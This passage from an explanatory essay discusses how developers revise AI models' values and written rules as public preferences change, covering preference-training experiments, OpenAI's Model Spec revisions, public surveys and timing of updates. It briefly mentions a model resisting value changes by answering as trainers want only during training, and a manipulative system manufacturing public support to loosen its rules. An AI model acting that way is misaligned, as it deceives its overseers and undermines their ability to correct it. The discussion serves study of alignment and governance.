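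The researchers then applied three preference algorithms, using two common datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. The algorithms were proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning step in much RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, a relative of DPO that does not refer back to the starting model. They found that stances hardly moved, which they attribute to a small value gap between the preferred and rejected answers. These answers mostly differ in length, tone and style, so comparing them gives little information about values.

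To test this explanation, they generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supportive answer was always the preferred one in one condition and always the rejected one in the other. The table gives the change in support in percentage points.

| Algorithm | Abortion, UltraFeedback | Immigration, UltraFeedback | Climate change, UltraFeedback | Immigration, artificial pairs favouring support |
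|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +5 | +11 | +20 | 0 |
| DPO | +7 | +2 | +1 | +53 |
| SimPO | +11 | +18 | +27 | +15 |

Some changes under UltraFeedback are too large to call minimal. One was a rise of 27 points, compared with 38 points from supervised fine-tuning. The value-gap explanation fits DPO very well, but PPO and SimPO moved immigration stances at least as far with ordinary data as with pairs designed to move them. That comparison is rough because the starting models may have differed.

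When the artificial pairs favoured opposition to immigration, which the model rarely expressed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards that stance. This may be partly because DPO raises an answer's odds relative to the starting model. If training multiplies those odds by 20, a stance that began at 50% reaches 95%, while one that began at 5% reaches only 51%. PPO barely moved the model in either direction, though a weaker penalty for diverging from the starting model allowed larger changes.

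A developer's new comparisons may therefore not cover what has changed. If people have come to care more about privacy, but her annotators still choose between two answers that treat privacy alike, the new data will mainly update the model's style. Giving recent data more weight, as NS-DPO does, would not help. She needs pairs in which only one answer protects privacy. She may also need new examples for supervised fine-tuning, which moved the score further than DPO did in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and value in Zhang and colleagues' results.

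Bhatia and colleagues trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the artificial pairs were far more one-sided than most real disagreements. However, they cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as evidence that the pattern extends beyond values. A model may also resist changes to its values, for example by giving the answers its trainers want only during training.

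Zhang and colleagues report that models' values have become more concentrated from one generation to the next in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. If that made values harder to change, developers would have a reason to re-balance early. But the evidence for this concentration comes mostly from plots that reduce ten dimensions to two, and the paper's own measure of spread is higher for GPT-5 (0.150) than for GPT-4o (0.116) or GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.099). Zhang and colleagues also find that successive releases have different value profiles, so concentrated values can still change. A new release can correct the balance or accidentally disturb it. Developers can catch accidental changes by putting the same value questions to the old and new models before replacing one with the other.

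### Revising the written rules

Companies also write down how they want their models to balance objectives. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. Developers can revise a document faster than a model, and readers can see what has changed.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) handles conflicts between objectives by ranking instructions instead of weighting them. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, come next, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions and finally guidelines. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one normally wins.

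The lower levels partly determine how a model responds when one person's preferences change. Hints in the conversation or the user's history can override a guideline, such as a default tone. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these defaults "shouldn't quietly drift", and that an explicit request keeps any change visible. The model can therefore adapt to gradual changes in a user's taste, but not in how truthful she seems to want it to be.

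OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that it now has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed most of the detailed guidance on style, because it now relies on each user's feedback and context to determine how she wants the model to respond. Objectivity is still an exception. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what she seems to want to hear.

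The new version includes a case much like that of Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. As Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes it, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. When he later wants a chocolate dessert, the model should ask him once and place the order if he confirms. If he is buying cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask at all. Letting the user override his earlier request after one reminder seems reasonable for a dessert, but it does not cover the harder version of Alice's case, in which the assistant had itself weakened her resolve, because she would confirm that order too.

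The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. Anthropic, too, has said it expects to revise its document, but the difference in form affects how a shift in values reaches the model. A rule about privacy stays the same until someone rewrites it, whereas a general instruction to act with good judgment may produce different behaviour as the model's understanding of good judgment changes with its training data. A document based on character therefore needs fewer revisions, but outsiders are less likely to notice when the model's behaviour has changed.

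Revising a rule does not by itself change a model's behaviour. OpenAI aims to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of its present models and acknowledges that training can lag behind. In its own tests, OpenAI found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Newer models generally comply more often, but not always. Because these figures measure overall compliance, finding out whether a particular revision worked requires a separate test of that rule.

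Changing opinion is only one reason for revisions. The reasons OpenAI lists are public feedback, problems found in testing, changes in safety policy, and new products and capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should interact with teenagers and removed guidance written for older models.

### Asking the public

OpenAI has also directly asked people outside the company what they prefer. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained each ranking.

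The researchers then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the written rules. Its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. If the researchers counted agreement pair by pair, guessing would score 50%, so 80% is good but well short of complete agreement. The figure also partly reflects the model's earlier training, because OpenAI had already trained it on data about human preferences. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

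OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked them against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, including that participants would want the assistant to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent.

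Staff then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. One adopted change reworded the guidance on political content, according to a vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). The news site LLMBase lists tailored political content and erotica for adults among the proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. OpenAI's general explanation is that participants judged single answers without having to consider wider effects, such as political persuasion aimed at millions of people. That is a fair reason not to treat the rankings as votes, but it also means that public input had the least influence on the issues where the public disagreed most with OpenAI.

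A more basic limitation for detecting shifts is that the exercise recorded preferences only once, and OpenAI acknowledges that its methods do not capture how preferences change over time. OpenAI had run earlier pilot studies with around 1,000 people, but two surveys can show a trend only if they share questions. Repeating some of the 2025 prompts each year, with the same answers and instructions, would turn them into an anchor set. OpenAI has published the data, so outside researchers could do this too.

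### When to update

A developer has to decide how long a shift in preferences must last before she changes a default. This depends on how much harm is done by lag, which means serving people according to a preference they have given up, and by overreaction, which means acting on one they are about to drop. If a month of overreaction does three times as much harm as a month of lag, she should update once she is at least 75% sure that the shift will last, because at 75% the expected harms of waiting and updating are equal (0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3). If it does nine times as much harm, she should be at least 90% sure.

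Waiting makes her surer. Suppose that lasting shifts never disappear and that half of the remaining temporary ones disappear every three months. The odds that a surviving shift is a lasting one then double each quarter, which gives these waiting times:

| Initial chance that the shift will last | Both mistakes equally costly | Overreaction three times as costly | Overreaction nine times as costly |
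|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No wait | 6 months | 12 months |
| 20% | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |

If it took a year for the number of temporary shifts to halve, every wait would be four times as long. That may be more realistic for some opinions, since the spike in Americans naming civil rights as the country's most important problem took about two years to subside. The calculation also assumes that the developer decides only once. If she can easily reverse an update, overreacting does less harm and she can act sooner. This is a reason to try a change in a prompt before building it into training.

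The harm a mistake does may also depend on the direction of the shift. An assistant that becomes too careful about privacy annoys people, but they can repeat the request. One that becomes too careless may reveal a diagnosis to a whole team, which nobody can undo. A developer can therefore require less evidence for a shift towards more privacy than for one towards less.

The evidence for a shift depends on whose answers are counted. If the assistant helped cause the change, its heaviest users will show it most strongly, and they also supply most of the feedback. Suppose support for a more permissive default rises from 40% to 60% among daily users but only from 40% to 45% among people who hardly use AI. The five-point rise is better evidence of a change that would have happened without the assistant, but it is harder to detect because it is smaller.

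Light users tend to differ from heavy ones in other ways, such as age, so the developer should match the groups as closely as she can. If a large gap remains, she should apply the tests of legitimacy before updating. People with little exposure will become harder to find, so she should record a baseline early.

Some commitments should not depend on such surveys. OpenAI's 2025 red lines include never allowing its models to facilitate mass violence, weapons of mass destruction, child abuse, persecution or mass surveillance. They also prohibit using the models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. The case for exempting these two prohibitions from surveys is especially strong, because a system free to manipulate people could produce the public support needed to relax its other rules. Protections for minorities could also be exempt. In 1996 most Americans opposed recognising same-sex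 marriages, and an assistant that followed majority opinion would have treated same-sex couples accordingly.

A fixed rule can also lock in its authors' prejudices, so fixing a short list of prohibitions is safer than fixing a complete moral outlook. OpenAI's root rules are mostly prohibitions, and when two of them conflict, the model should default to inaction.

A company can change any rule it writes for its models. According to thezvi, the red lines stayed the same in October 2026, but OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. He reports Claude Opus's assessment that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Even so, letting users override a rule that nobody could override before deserves a public explanation.

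There are good arguments for adapting the remaining defaults quickly. An outdated default affects everyone who does not know how to change it. It can also delay people's adaptation to new conditions, as slow-updating assistants did in Tomašev and colleagues' simulations. Waiting for certainty favours whatever the developer recorded first, which may never have accurately described what people wanted.

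The case for stability is that people need to know what an assistant will do. A business that builds a product on a model cannot work with rules that change every few weeks. OpenAI says it wants the Model Spec to evolve without becoming "an unstable moving target". Frequent updates also speed up the feedback loop between a model and its users, and they give people more reason to run campaigns of false feedback.

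These arguments are stronger for some parts of a model's behaviour than for others. A model can adapt its tone to an individual user immediately, since she is the one affected by a mistake and can correct it in her next message. A default on political content or privacy affects people who never chose it, including people outside the conversation, so developers should wait for evidence from repeated surveys before changing it.

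OpenAI decides what goes into its Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The public can comment, but comments are less likely to change higher-ranking rules. This puts people who understand the models in charge, but they work for a company that may profit from the result. A more independent arrangement would let outsiders choose the survey questions, publish the evidence for each change along with the proposals the company rejected, and require an outside body's agreement before anyone weakened a root rule.
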